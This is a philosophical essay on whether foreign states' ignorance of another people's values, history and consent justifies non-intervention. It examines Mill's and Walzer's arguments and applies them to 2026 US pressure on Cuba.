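# Outsiders' ignorance of a community's internal life as a ground for non-intervention

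## What the argument from ignorance says

Non-intervention is the principle that states should leave one another's internal affairs alone. People defend it for many reasons, including that wars kill, that respect for borders keeps the peace, and that peoples have a right to run their own politics. Another old reason is that foreigners do not know enough. They have not lived under the institutions they propose to change, and they are badly placed to judge what the people living under them want. In *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that a people's own struggle is almost the only good evidence outsiders have of what they want. In *The Moral Standing of States* (1980), the American political theorist Michael Walzer argued that outsiders must presume that a government fits its people.

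In 2026, the United States government believes that Cuba's Communist government rules its people badly and that some other government would rule them better. Orinoco Tribune's *President Díaz-Canel* reports that President Trump has called the country a "failed nation". Hindustan Times' *The Wealthy Miami Residents Who Are Plotting Cuba's Future* reports that he has also imposed an oil blockade and floated a "friendly takeover", and it describes a group of rich Cuban-Americans who have spent months drafting plans for what would follow. Washington has other motives too. Secretary of State Marco Rubio calls Cuba a threat to American security, and some Cuban-Americans close to the administration talk of investing billions. But even if the officials in charge sincerely want Cubans to be better off, and are right about how bad the government is, someone might still tell them to stay out because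 they do not know Cuba.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan (1996), in *Intervention and Collective Self-Determination*, defines intervention as coercion, compulsion or manipulation by an outside agent, meant to change or preserve a state's policies or practices. The agent must intend to bring about or prevent a change but need not succeed, so the blockade is an intervention even if it leaves the government standing. Intervention does not require soldiers. Secretly bribing officials counts, and so does planting agents who dictate what newspapers print. Repelling another state's attack and honest argument do not count, and McMahan leaves some cases open, such as foreign aid with conditions attached. Here, insiders are members of the political community whose affairs are in question, and outsiders are everyone else.

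### The argument in steps

Set out in order, the argument runs:

1. Outsiders may intervene in a people's affairs only if they know, or have strong evidence for, certain facts about that people.
2. Outsiders do not know these facts.
3. Outsiders cannot reliably learn them, or not before they would have to act.
4. So outsiders should not intervene.

Step 2 is weak without step 3. An official who does not know something can order a study, so step 2 alone is a reason to wait for the results but not to stay out afterwards.

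Step 1 needs more defence than it usually gets. Ignorance alone supports neither side, because an official who cannot tell whether Cubans would be better off after an intervention also cannot tell whether they would be better off without one. Step 1 favours non-intervention by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to intervene. Walzer does this with a presumption, which is something to be treated as true until strong enough evidence rebuts it. Anyone who uses the argument needs a reason for placing the burden on that side. The reason may be that the harm of an intervention is more certain than the good, or that the country belongs to the people who live in it. In the second case, the argument depends on something other than ignorance.

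The argument also has a limited range. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Armed Humanitarian Intervention* explains that most defenders of such intervention confine it to the gravest cases, such as genocide and ethnic cleansing. In those cases a foreigner needs very little local knowledge. Walzer remarks that we can always assume the victims, at least, condemn murder, slavery and mass expulsion. Ignorance matters for what he calls "ordinary" oppression, the censorship and arbitrary arrests of a common dictatorship, where it is unclear how the people living under it see their situation.

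### What outsiders may not know

Walzer argues that foreigners know too little about a people's history, its conflicts and harmonies, its cultural affinities, and its loyalties and resentments, among other things. Most of this concerns what the people value, how its institutions came about, and whether it accepts its government.

McMahan takes an example about values from Graham Greene's novel *The Comedians*. One character, a committed opponent of the Haitian dictator "Papa Doc" Duvalier, thinks he might fight for Duvalier if the American Marines landed, because "At least he's Haitian." A foreign planner could correctly count this man among the dictator's enemies and still be wrong about which side he would take. McMahan thinks the attitude is typical of post-colonial times, but he also cites the philosopher Christopher Morris, who observes that before the twentieth century most peoples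 lived under foreign rulers and seemed to prefer just rule by foreigners to unjust rule by their own kind. Because peoples vary in how much they mind foreign rule, the planner would have to find out how a particular people feels and could not infer it from general knowledge of human nature.

Outsiders may not know how a community's institutions came about, as Nicaragua in the late 1970s illustrates. The Sandinista rebels lost a first campaign against the Somoza government in September 1978, then resumed fighting in the summer of 1979 and won. By Walzer's account, they spent the months between rearming and negotiating a much broader revolutionary front, and to do so they had to commit themselves fairly explicitly to the kind of regime they would set up. A foreign adviser who arrived afterwards could read every clause of the new government's programme without knowing which clauses the rebels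 believed in and which they had conceded to win an ally. If he had one of the concessions removed as bad policy, the coalition might break up.

Cubans give conflicting accounts of whether the people accept their government. Luis Manuel Otero Alcántara, an artist and former political prisoner, told Fox News in August that Cubans are waiting for the dictatorship to collapse and for foreign powers to help them (Ramos 2026, *Luis Manuel Otero Alcántara*). President Miguel Díaz-Canel replied to Washington's talk of regime change that "the future of Cuba will never be decided in the north". Neither man is a neutral witness, since Otero Alcántara was speaking from the United States a month after his release and Díaz-Canel heads the government in question. The philosopher Jonathan Parry (2025) cautions in *Intervention and Consent* that the opinions of the Cuban diaspora in the United States often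 differ from those of the typical citizen on the island, since political disagreement is one reason people leave.

Silence is not much better as evidence. Walzer points out that people who have every right to rebel may hold back because they think a rebellion would fail, are used to the government, or feel loyal to its leaders. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a country is quiet out of fear or loyalty.

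These questions are best kept apart because evidence that answers one may be useless for another. A poll in which Cubans spoke freely could show Washington how many of them accept their government without explaining how the country's institutions took their present form. A good historian could explain the institutions but might be unable to predict the poll's result.

### Relativism, prudence and the people's right to decide

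The argument from ignorance allows that one regime can be better than another. It therefore differs from relativism, the view that there is no truth about which regime is better, or only a truth relative to each culture. A relativist would object to Washington's claim that Cuba could be better governed, however much Washington knew about Cuba. Walzer rejects relativism. The Italian nationalist Giuseppe Mazzini had declared that forms of government are only ever a national question. Walzer answers that the philosophical question is universal, though only a national process may rightly settle the political one. He also holds that an undemocratic government cannot represent its people, whatever the people think. *A Few Words on Mill, Walzer, and Nonintervention* counts Mill and Walzer among liberals committed to basic and universal human rights, and credits liberals with some of the strongest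 reasons for a strict rule of non-intervention.

Someone can consistently accept the argument from ignorance and believe in universal principles, because applying a universal principle to a particular community requires local facts. A person can be certain that every government ought to rest on the consent of the governed and have no idea whether a particular country's government does. Similarly, a doctor who thinks that medicine is the same everywhere still won't prescribe for a patient she has not examined. If anything, the argument suits the universalist better than the relativist, because saying that outsiders do not know which government would be better for Cubans assumes that the question has an answer.

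Prudential objections, which hold that intervention will cost too much or fail, are harder to separate from the argument from ignorance. Dorf on Law's *Humanitarian Intervention* (2026), written during the American and Israeli war against Iran, requires that the expected humanitarian benefit of an armed intervention outweigh the expected damage. It also raises concerns about a low chance of success, a wider war, and aggressors who later cite a sincere rescue as a precedent. Its example of a relatively easy case is Allied bombing of the railway lines to Auschwitz, which could not have started a world war because one was already under way. Whether a war will spread has little to do with how well anyone understands the people it is meant to help.

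The objections from ignorance and from imprudence sometimes overlap. Eyal (2026), in *Trump's regime change playbook*, argues that American officials are wrong if they believe they can control what follows a collapse in Havana. That might be because nobody can predict the aftermath of a collapse, or because Americans misread Cubans. In the second case, ignorance makes the policy imprudent. Mill's wording helps to distinguish the two objections. He thought that outsiders can seldom be at all sure that an intervention, even if successful, will benefit a people.

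The most important remaining distinction is between epistemic and value-based grounds for non-intervention. An epistemic ground is a reason against intervening that depends on what the outsider does not know, while a value-based ground would hold even if the outsider knew everything relevant. The English politician Richard Cobden gives a nearly pure example of a value-based ground in *Nonintervention*. He denies that any foreign state has a right to interfere by force in another's domestic concerns, "even to confer a benefit on it, without its own consent". He then says he thinks he knows more of the Hungarians and Italians, whose struggles for freedom he had supported, than most people in England, so his reason for staying out cannot be that he knows too little.

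The value in question is usually self-determination, meaning a people's control over its own political life. McMahan distinguishes this control from having a state or a democracy. Poland and Czechoslovakia had their own states throughout the Cold War, but the Soviet Union dominated both. A people whose home-grown rulers hold no elections may still be self-determining to some degree, although McMahan concedes that this control is worth little if the rulers are tyrants.

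The same presumption against intervening can rest on outsiders' ignorance or on political principles. Walzer's 1980 essay supports it by saying that foreigners "don't know enough" about another state's history. *The politics of rescue* bases it on opposition to empire and commitment to self-determination, without mentioning what foreigners know.

### Supposing the ignorance gone

We can test whether someone's objection to intervening rests on the outsider's ignorance by asking whether it would still hold if the outsider had full knowledge of what the people value, how their institutions came about and whether they accept their government. If it would not, the ground is epistemic.

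Walzer comes close to running this test himself. He imagines an Algeria whose revolutionaries promised a secular democracy but produced a repressive military and religious regime with deep roots in Algerian history and culture. The Swedish government has a chemical that, if added to the water supply, would turn every Algerian into a Swedish-style social democrat with no sense of loss. (McMahan's definition covers this because it is manipulation.) Nobody would die and the plan would succeed, so prudential objections do not apply. Walzer also assumes that Swedish social democracy is far better than the regime. He is still certain that the Swedes should not use the chemical, because Algerian religion and politics are values for the Algerians that a foreign valuation cannot override. Since he objects even when ignorance is assumed away, his objection is value-based.

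A paragraph later he adds that the case would be no different if Algeria had a democratic or feminist movement, because foreigners "cannot judge the relative strength of such movements". That reason depends on ignorance, so it would not apply to a well-informed Sweden. In the same sentence he says that foreigners may not let such a movement stand in for the whole people until it has won enough support to transform the country's politics on its own. This second reason would hold however much foreigners knew, and the test is useful for passages like this one, which combine the two kinds of reason.

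Parry's example of a refused rescue complicates the test. Angie is unjustly attacking Vicky. Robert could stop her by force, but Vicky, who is competent to decide, tells him not to. Her refusal might matter as evidence, since she may know better than Robert whether a rescue would go well, or it might matter because the decision is hers. Parry thinks the second explanation is the natural one, and it is the only one left if Robert knows everything. But if Vicky had agreed to the rescue, her agreement would have removed the objection to it, whatever Robert knew. Walzer allows the same for peoples, since he thinks it would be odd to accuse invaders of any crime if a clear majority welcomes them. So the test clearly separates the grounds for non-intervention only if the outsider knows everything and the people has still not agreed.

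Suppose Washington learns for certain that most Cubans would live better, by their own standards, under a different government, but that most do not want Americans to install it. Anyone who objected only that Americans do not understand Cuba would no longer have an objection. Eyal's objection would still apply if even perfect knowledge of Cubans would not let Washington steer the aftermath. Díaz-Canel's claim about who decides Cuba's future would be unaffected, whatever one thinks of him, because it never depended on how much Washington knows. The extreme case is an outsider, perhaps an AI, that knows every fact about a community, including what its members think in private.

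## Mill's view: outsiders have no good evidence except a people's own struggle

Mill published *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* in December 1859, annoyed at English politicians who kept saying that England had stayed out of foreign quarrels because no English interest was at stake. He complains in the essay (reprinted in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XXI*, Mill and Taylor 1984) that such talk makes the country sound selfish, and that hardly anyone has yet considered non-interference as a moral question. He sees much merit both in helping one's neighbours throw off oppression and in the view that one nation is "incompetent to judge and act for another". His own argument is narrower than this general claim of incompetence.

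Mill holds that wars of conquest are wrong. So is helping a government hold down its own people, because a government that cannot get obedience without foreign support ought not to exist. When a civil war is so evenly balanced that neither side can win soon, he thinks the neighbours may insist on a compromise. He finds it harder to judge whether to help a people fighting for free institutions against native rulers who rely only on domestic strength. He thinks a free country should generally not help, because it can seldom have any assurance that its help would do the people good.

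His doubt rests on the view that free institutions are worth little to a people who will not keep them. Suppose England drove out some country's despot and left a parliament behind. If the inhabitants did not care enough about the parliament to defend it, Mill thinks they would lose their freedom within a few years or months. The new government, a general or a small group of plotters might take it away, perhaps leaving the parliament standing as a mere form. So an English minister who wants to know whether intervening would do good has to find out how much the people would sacrifice to stay free. Mill thinks the only test of any real value is whether the people, "or a sufficient portion of them to prevail in the contest", will brave labour and danger for their liberation.

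Mill calls a people's own struggle a test of whether it has become fit for popular institutions. Dislike of a ruler doesn't show this fitness, because many people who would welcome a dictator's fall would not risk prison to stop his successor from abusing power.

Mill makes an exception to the rule when a foreign army is holding the people down. A people devoted to freedom and capable of running free institutions may still lose to a much stronger foreign power, so its defeat does not show that it valued freedom too little. Mill's example is Hungary's rising against Austria. The Hungarians had shown they were likely to win when Russia sent its army to help Austria, and he thinks England would have acted honourably by declaring that if Russia helped one side, England would help the other. Mill limits the rule to peoples he calls civilized, and holds that "barbarians" have no rights as a nation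 except to treatment that would fit them to become one.

### The struggle as evidence and the struggle as a school

In the same passage, Mill also claims that a struggle for freedom helps develop the feelings and virtues a people needs to keep it, as well as showing whether they have them. He says these qualities have the best chance of arising during a hard struggle to win freedom. People become attached to what they have fought for, and they learn to put their country's interest above their own in a contest where many make sacrifices for it.

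Unlike the claim about schooling, the claim about evidence is an epistemic ground for non-intervention, because it depends on the outsider's ignorance. If Washington knew exactly how much Cubans would sacrifice for free institutions, it would not need to wait for a revolt to find out. But if Cubans lacked the habits that free institutions require, and could acquire them only by winning their own freedom, Washington would have a reason to stay out however much it knew.

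In *The Principles of Political Economy*, Mill keeps the two kinds of reason apart when he discusses a government's interference with its own citizens. He first says that people generally understand their own business better than the government does, and care about it more. He then argues that even if the government overcame this disadvantage by employing all the nation's most eminent intellect and talent, it should still leave a large part of society's affairs to the people concerned, because managing their own affairs is an essential part of their practical education. He counts this among the strongest reasons against extending the government's work.

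*A Few Words on Mill, Walzer, and Nonintervention* gives a version of the schooling claim, that peoples could develop the capacity to govern themselves only behind secure borders. But people can accept a claim like this and intervene anyway. Walzer (2007), in *Mill's “A few words on non-intervention”*, recalls that during the Vietnam War nearly every American political and military leader repeated the Millian claim that Vietnamese freedom depended on what the Vietnamese would sacrifice for it.

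The schooling claim is also a poor reason for refusing every kind of help. Mill says of poor relief that when discouragement has paralysed a person's energies, assistance is "a tonic, not a sedative", provided that it gives him a better hope of succeeding by his own efforts and does not replace them. By the same reasoning, a foreign power could send rifles to a losing rebellion and leave the fighting to the rebels, who would presumably still learn from it. Yet in the 1859 essay Mill would seldom allow a free country to give such rebels more than the moral support of its opinion. The claim about evidence explains this restriction better, since a rebellion that depends on foreign rifles no longer shows what the people would have done without them.

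### From a person to a people

Mill makes a similar argument about individuals in *On Liberty*, published the same year. He holds that society may restrain a person to protect others but not for his own good, partly because even ordinary people have far better means of knowing their own feelings and circumstances than any outsider has. Society has to rely on general presumptions, which may be false and which outsiders may misapply even when they are true. The strongest argument, he says, is that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, it probably interferes wrongly. At best, its members are acting on their opinion of what is good for other people, and very often they are only objecting to what they themselves dislike.

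Mill uses the example of an unsafe bridge to show when a bystander may intervene. If a man is about to step onto it and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, nobody but the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, so the bystander should warn him and let him go. A revolution is more like the risky bridge. The people who would face the reprisals are best placed to judge what freedom is worth to them, and a foreign government that starts a war on their behalf makes that judgement for them.

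A people is only partly comparable to a person, because it does not know its own mind in the way a person does. Each Cuban knows what she thinks of the government, but neither she nor the president knows in the same way what millions of others think. Her evidence about their views comes from conversation, rumour and what she sees in the street, and a foreigner may be able to get some of it too.

The members of a people also disagree, and some of them have power over the rest. Mill's case for leaving individuals alone in what concerns only themselves does not defend a government that jails its critics, because that government injures other people, while a man who manages his own life badly mainly harms himself. Mill warns that the will of the people means in practice the will of the most numerous or the most active part of them, and sometimes of those who merely succeed in passing for the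 majority.

In *On Liberty*, Mill applies the principle of liberty to a whole community, the Mormons. A writer of the day had proposed what he called a "civilizade" to stamp out polygamy among them. Mill detested polygamy, which he thought deepened women's subjection, but he denied that outsiders may impose civilization by force on a community whose suffering members have not asked them for help. He also required that anyone dissatisfied be free to leave. Appealing for help is easier than revolting, so this test is easier to pass than the one he set for peoples under native tyrants. It has a similar weakness, though, because Mill held that everyone directly concerned appeared to be satisfied if nobody appealed, and a wife with little money or say in public affairs might find it hard to appeal to anyone.

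Three years later he was less ready to let a visible part of a people speak for the whole. *The Contest in America* (1862, in the same Mill and Taylor volume) answers English writers who held that the Southern states had a right to leave the Union once they showed they were ready to fight for it. The Confederates were braving danger, but Mill replies that taking up arms does not justify itself, and he asks whose will the secession expressed. Nobody had consulted the four million slaves. Even among whites, he doubted that secession had begun with a majority anywhere but in South Carolina, and he says that people in many places voted under a reign of terror. The same question applies to his own test of 1859, which requires only a portion of the people large enough to win.

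### What revolt and silence tell an outsider

Invented numbers can illustrate how much an outsider can learn from a revolt, or from the lack of one. Suppose a foreign official thinks there is a 50% chance that most people in a dictatorship reject the regime. The chance that a revolt will break out during the years he is watching is 10% if they do reject it and 1% if they do not.

In a group of 1,000 such countries, most people would reject the regime in 500, and 50 of those would have a revolt. Only 5 of the other 500 would have one. Most people would therefore reject the regime in 50 of the 55 countries with a revolt, or about 91%, so an official who sees a revolt should raise his estimate from 50% to 91%. Most people would also reject it in 450 of the 945 countries without a revolt, or about 48%, so an official who sees no revolt should lower his estimate only from 50% to 48%.

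Silence tells him so little because revolts are rare even where people hate their government. He would expect quiet 90% of the time if most people rejected the regime and 99% of the time if they did not, so quiet does little to separate the two possibilities. Other invented figures give different results:

| Kind of country | Chance of revolt if most reject the regime | Chance of revolt if most do not | Official's figure after a revolt | Official's figure after quiet |
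|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dictatorship above | 10% | 1% | 91% | 48% |
| A harsher dictatorship | 1% | 0.1% | 91% | Just under 50% |
| A government that tolerates protest (any mass protest counts as a revolt) | 80% | 1% | 99% | 17% |
| A dictatorship with a well-armed minority | 10% | 5% | 67% | 49% |

The absence of protest is good evidence that most people accept the government when protest is easy, but almost no evidence under harsh repression. A revolt is weaker evidence of what the people want when a minority could start it without the rest, which was Mill's complaint about the Confederates.

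A long period without a revolt is stronger evidence than a short one, but only to a limited degree. If ten such periods passed without a revolt, and the chances in each did not depend on what happened in the others, the official's figure would fall from 50% to about 28%. In a real dictatorship the periods are not independent, because the police who prevented a revolt in the first are probably still there in the tenth. The extra years of quiet may show only that the police are effective at preventing revolt.

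This weakens one of Mill's inferences. He writes as if a people that cannot win its liberty from merely domestic oppressors must not love it enough, but the absence of a successful revolt is poor evidence for that. His advice to stay out is easier to defend. An official at 48% is far from sure that most people want the regime gone, let alone that they would defend what replaced it. If the burden of proof is on whoever wants to intervene, he should stay out. Mill puts the burden there in domestic affairs, where anyone who recommends government interference must make a strong case. But the official would be staying out because he does not know what the people want, and he could not honestly claim that their silence showed they were content.

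Outsiders' ignorance is a weaker reason for staying out once a revolt has begun. A foreign official then has fairly good evidence that most people reject the regime, though he still does not know whether they could maintain a free government. He would learn more from Mill's test, the people's own struggle, but that test is complete only when enough people have joined the fight to win, and by then they hardly need foreign help.

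### Strength, coordination and fear

The main objection to Mill's test is that a revolt depends on strength, coordination and fear as well as on desire. Mill accepts the point about strength when the opposing army is foreign, but not when it is native. Yet a people can be as helpless against its own ruler's tanks as against a neighbour's, and its defeat is then an equally poor sign of what it wanted.

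The point about coordination also appears in Mill's *Principles*, which describes factory hands who would all be better off working nine hours a day instead of ten, at nearly the same wages. Any one of them who stopped after nine hours while the others went on would lose a tenth of his pay, or his job. So they may all want the shorter day and still all work ten hours. Would-be rebels are in a similar position. Each might gladly join a crowd of a hundred thousand, but the first few to arrive in the square will be arrested. And when people hide their real political views in public, which is called preference falsification, it can keep would-be rebels from learning how many others would come.

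Fear also makes the test less reliable. Two peoples may love liberty equally, while one risks a night in jail for protesting and the other risks being shot. Outsiders who judge by willingness to face danger will probably see more protest under the milder government. A dictator could then make his subjects look more contented by punishing protest more harshly.

Mill's best reply is that he is testing whether free institutions would survive after the foreigners went home, which takes strength, coordination and courage as well as a wish to be free. If the people could not organise against one dictator, they may not manage it against the next general who tries to seize power. The qualities listed as distortions in the objection would then be among those the test ought to detect.

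This reply is sound but incomplete. Keeping power is usually easier than taking it, so a people that has failed to revolt, or has revolted and lost, may still be able to keep a freedom that someone else helped it win. Before an intervention the dictator has the army, the police and the treasury. Afterwards, people who could never have beaten him may control all three, and they can meet and speak openly, which makes it much easier to coordinate. West Germany and Japan have kept the democratic constitutions they adopted under Allied occupation, though neither people had overthrown its own wartime rulers. Mill himself mentions an English intervention in Portugal, made without actual force, that stopped the popular party just as it seemed about to win. He says it looked like a dishonest backing of the government against the people but proved a healing measure, and within a few years the rebel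 leaders were ministers of the crown they had fought. He had good reason to write that helping rebels can "seldom" be right, rather than never.

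## Walzer's view: outsiders must presume that a government fits its people

Mill tells outsiders what evidence to wait for, while Walzer is more concerned with what they should assume until they have it. He wrote *The Moral Standing of States* in reply to four critics, who complained that the rule against intervention in his book *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) protected tyrants. Walzer answers that his real subject is the political community underlying the state, a people with a shared history and obligations to one another. Members of the community have no duty to defend their government against foreigners. The government is only their means of defending their common life, and it sometimes represses that life instead.

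A foreigner, however, always deals with a state, which Walzer describes as a union of people and government, rather than with the community alone. He must decide whether to treat that union as real.

### From ignorance to a presumption

Walzer argues, in a single paragraph, that foreigners who say a government has nothing to do with its people can only be speculating, because they know too little about the history of the union between the two and have no direct experience of it. Study can supply some of the history. But an American official could read every book on Cuba without gaining direct experience, which is more like what a woman knows about her own family.

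Because foreigners lack both knowledge and judgement about the community, Walzer concludes that neither can determine their conduct, "in the first instance at least". They still have to treat the country in some way, so he says they must make what he calls a morally necessary presumption that there is a certain "fit" between the community and its government, and that the state is legitimate. They must take the country to be a people governed according to its own traditions, not a gang of rulers looking after themselves.

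Outsiders' ignorance does not by itself justify presuming that a government fits its people, because ignorance supports neither side. Fit is not obviously the best guess either, since Walzer himself says that countries with tyrannical governments make up most of international society. A tyranny may still suit its people's traditions in some way, but he does not estimate how often this happens. His presumption therefore resembles a court's presumption of innocence, which judges apply even where most defendants turn out to be guilty. It needs a justification other than probability, as Walzer acknowledges by calling it "morally necessary".

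Walzer thinks a second presumption follows from the first, that citizens would think themselves bound to resist an attack on their state and would in fact resist. He says this expectation establishes the ban on invasion, but he does not say that citizens actually have a duty to fight. Foreign officials can argue, perhaps rightly, that a tyrant's subjects owe him nothing, but they may not go to war on that basis while substantial numbers of his subjects are prepared to fight. If nobody comes forward to defend the state, the invasion is a lesser crime than aggression, or no crime at all.

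Resistance is weak evidence that a government fits its people, though. Greene's Haitian would resist the Marines, as Walzer reasonably predicts, but only because Duvalier is Haitian too. McMahan calls this a weak sense in which a state can belong to a people, because rulers who are "one's own kind" may be entirely corrupt and indifferent to everyone else. Walzer could not infer from such resistance that the dictatorship expressed Haitian political life.

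McMahan's definition of intervention also covers more than the presumption forbids. Walzer says in a footnote that his book concerned only military intervention, although its arguments rule out any attempt by outsiders to determine a country's constitution. He does not mean to rule out all diplomatic and economic pressure, and he admits that it is hard to say which kinds are forbidden. An oil blockade designed to replace Cuba's government would probably be forbidden, but a threat to cut trade unless Cuba released some prisoners might be allowed.

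### Legitimate abroad, illegitimate at home

Walzer argues that a state can be presumptively legitimate in international society and actually illegitimate at home, because the first judgement is addressed to outsiders and the second to the state's own people. At home, he applies a democratic and narrow standard, which is whether the government represents the political life of the community. If it does not, the people have a right to rebel.

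When the question is whether foreigners may go to war, the people's opinions do matter, along with their habits, religious convictions and political culture. An authoritarian regime may reflect a widely shared, possibly mistaken, view of the world, but Walzer denies that producing such a regime is a sign of collective derangement. He adds that no people has ever chosen its institutions freely, from the full range of alternatives, at a single moment. If foreigners had to respect only institutions chosen that way, they would not have to respect any.

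A critic asked Walzer how an attack aimed narrowly at a tyrant could deprive his subjects of any rights they still had. Walzer's answer is that anyone may argue that a government is illegitimate, but only its subjects may act on that argument. Their right to rebel includes a right not to rebel, and an invading army takes that choice away from them. Suppose most people in a dictatorship think the ruler intolerable but also think that a war would kill too many of their children. A foreign government that attacks him overrules their judgement about the war, even if it shares their view of him.

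Walzer therefore holds that foreign officials must act "as if" a tyranny were legitimate, meaning that they must not make war on it. They may still believe that it is illegitimate and condemn its crimes. Nardin, in *From Right to Intervene to Duty to Protect*, says that Walzer sees international society as a regime of toleration. The comparison is apt, but it makes ignorance look less important, because people can tolerate a neighbour's religion even after studying it for years and concluding that it is false.

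### What would rebut the presumption

Walzer lets foreigners disregard the presumption only when the absence of fit is "radically apparent". He thinks the evidence is sufficient when one nation within a larger state is in active revolt. He also lets a foreign power enter a civil war to counter another that has already intervened. When a government massacres or enslaves its own people, or expels very large numbers of them, he reverses the presumption, so foreigners ought to assume that there is either no fit or no community.

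Ordinary oppression falls well short of this. Mueller (2006), in *Michael Walzer on the Moral Legitimacy of States*, points out that a community can be self-determining in Walzer's sense even if none of its people can influence the government. On Mueller's reading, even a bloody repression would not justify an invasion.

"Radically apparent" sounds like a very demanding standard of proof. The official imagined earlier has good evidence that most people reject their regime, and after a revolt he is 91% sure of it. But if he needed a calculation to detect the lack of fit, it is hardly radically apparent.

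Yet Walzer seems to choose his exceptions more by the gravity of the abuse than by the strength of the evidence. Suppose a reliable leaked poll showed that nine in ten citizens of an ordinary dictatorship wanted it gone. The poll would be better evidence of a poor fit between government and people than many massacres are, because a government can murder a minority with everyone else's approval. Walzer's exceptions would allow foreign armies to stop the massacre but not to intervene because of the poll. Nardin reports that Walzer, in later work, insists there is "a chasm, with nastiness on one side and genocide on the other", rather than a continuum of abuses. An unpopular dictatorship is on the side of nastiness, however well foreigners can document its unpopularity.

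Charles Beitz, one of the four critics, returned to the dispute three decades later in *The Moral Standing of States Revisited* (2009). In his notes, he sets the phrase "radically apparent" beside a sentence from *Just and Unjust Wars*, in which Walzer says that when a government turns savagely on its own people, we must doubt whether there is a self-determining political community at all. The phrase concerns what foreigners can see, whereas the sentence concerns whether there is still a community for them to respect. The sentence explains much better why massacres, but not polls, count against the presumption that a government fits its people.

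### Why foreigners cannot measure support

The presumption would not stop foreigners from intervening for long if any good survey could rebut it. The argument from ignorance therefore depends on some reason why outsiders cannot learn what they are missing, and Walzer offers one when he discusses civil war.

In most civil wars, Walzer says, it is impossible to determine whether the government or the rebels have majority support. Most citizens hide if they can, profess to support whichever army controls their district, or try to guess the winner and join early. A village may cheer the rebels in March and the government's soldiers in April without anyone there changing his mind. A foreign power that intervenes and then holds an election will not learn much either, because the party it fought for will certainly win.

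Walzer thinks that outsiders can learn something about popular support from the course of a civil war. Soldiers and policemen come from families, villages and neighbourhoods, and he argues that they will not fight long or with discipline for a regime that has no social support. An extended insurrection therefore indicates popular support for the rebels, and extended resistance to it indicates popular support for the government. His example is the Viet Cong, who in his view could not have been sustained entirely from North Vietnam, despite Washington's claims. But when a war drags on, this evidence suggests only that both sides have some support, so an outsider who wants to join the side with the majority still cannot tell from it which side that is.

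Established tyrannies are almost as hard to judge. Walzer, writing in 1980, cites the recent revolution in Iran, where previously invisible political currents suddenly overwhelmed the Shah. He concludes that foreigners can never point to a tyranny and say that self-determination has clearly failed there. The example supports this conclusion, since an observer who had dismissed the Iranian opposition would have been badly wrong. It is weaker evidence that nobody could have found out what Iranians thought of the Shah, because predicting a revolution is harder than discovering that people want one.

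Walzer then goes further and says he is inclined to doubt that these issues are in any simple sense empirical, and that they are at any rate "not susceptible to empirical resolution". If he means only that there are no reliable measures of popular feeling, someone could prove him wrong by inventing one. But he also says that to intervene is to reject self-determination in principle, for being too slow or costly, or because its likely outcome is unattractive, and that no evidence could justify this. Even a perfect count of opinion would not answer that objection. His examples support the claim about measurement, but his objection in principle relies on a view about who has the right to decide. He says that foreigners may believe the rebels would win a free election, but have no right to make that belief definitive for other people.

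### Nicaragua between two wars

Walzer's fullest example, the Nicaraguan revolution, raises a problem that better information could not have solved. David Luban, another of the four critics, thought foreigners should have rescued the Sandinistas from their defeat in September 1978. Walzer replies that a rescue would have cut short the bargaining that the rebels later did before their second campaign. The intervening state and whichever faction it supported would have determined the character of the new government.

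A foreign minister who knew, in September 1978, what every Nicaraguan thought of Somoza and what every rebel faction wanted would still not have known what programme the opposition would agree on, because it had not yet agreed on one. He might have predicted the bargain correctly. But the bargaining also produced commitments, which the rebels made to particular allies who could hold them to their word. If he had installed a government with exactly the programme he predicted, no Nicaraguan would have promised another to carry it out.

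So foreigners could not have researched part of what they needed to know, because it did not yet exist. This is a better reason for waiting than the complaint that foreigners have not read enough history. But it applies only to the question of what should replace Somoza. The separate question of whether Nicaraguans accepted him may already have had an answer in September 1978.

Walzer says that intervening in Somoza's Nicaragua would have violated the right of Nicaraguans to shape their own institutions and to live under the institutions they had shaped. He does not claim that Somoza's government fitted its people, and his objection would hold even if everyone knew that it no longer did.

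Walzer says the Sandinistas never asked for foreign help, except for equipment to match what the government was getting. He regards a request for foreign armies as an admission of weakness at home. Rebels with the active and visible support of a clear majority could in principle invite an army in, but he does not believe any rebels reach that position until well after they have stopped needing one. By contrast, Beitz notes, the eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel thought that when an oppressed people asks for help, the request itself shows that the state has lost its unity, and with it its right against interference.

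Vattel's inference is too quick, because a faction can ask for help in the people's name. Walzer's is also a little quick, because rebels with wide popular support may still ask for help if the other side has tanks and they don't.

### Ignorance or respect?

After explaining what foreigners do not know, Walzer says that the presumption that a government fits its people "is simply the respect that foreigners owe to a historic community". Respect is a value-based reason for staying out, distinct from the epistemic reason that foreigners are ignorant of the community's internal life.

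One can read Walzer as resting the presumption on ignorance. He uses the word "hence" to connect what foreigners do not know to what they must presume. He says that knowledge cannot guide them "in the first instance", which suggests that it might later, and he allows evidence to rebut the presumption. On this reading, a foreigner who learns for certain that a government does not fit its people no longer has reason to presume that it does. Walzer's objection to his intervening then lapses, though he might still have prudential reasons to stay out.

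On the other reading, the presumption rests on respect, and ignorance is at most an additional reason for caution. Walzer says elsewhere in the essay that rights distribute the authority to make decisions, so a community's rights put some political choices off limits to foreign officials, even well-meaning ones. Learning more about those choices does not give an official the authority to make them. Walzer's certainty that Sweden should not put its chemical in Algeria's water and his treatment of Nicaragua also fit this reading.

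The two readings usually give the same advice:

| What foreigners know about an ordinary dictatorship | If the presumption rests on ignorance | If the presumption rests on respect |
|---|---|---|
| Very little | Stay out | Stay out |
| Most people accept the government | Stay out | Stay out |
| Most people reject the government and would welcome an invasion | The objection lapses | The objection lapses |
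| Most people reject the government but want to deal with it themselves | The objection lapses | Stay out |

They differ only in the last case. Foreigners seldom have such knowledge, so Walzer could write about actual wars without having to choose between them. Nardin is inclined to excuse inconsistencies in Walzer's work, on the ground that Walzer regards arguing about war as political persuasion, not philosophical proof. That may explain the ambiguity, but it leaves open what a well-informed foreigner should do.

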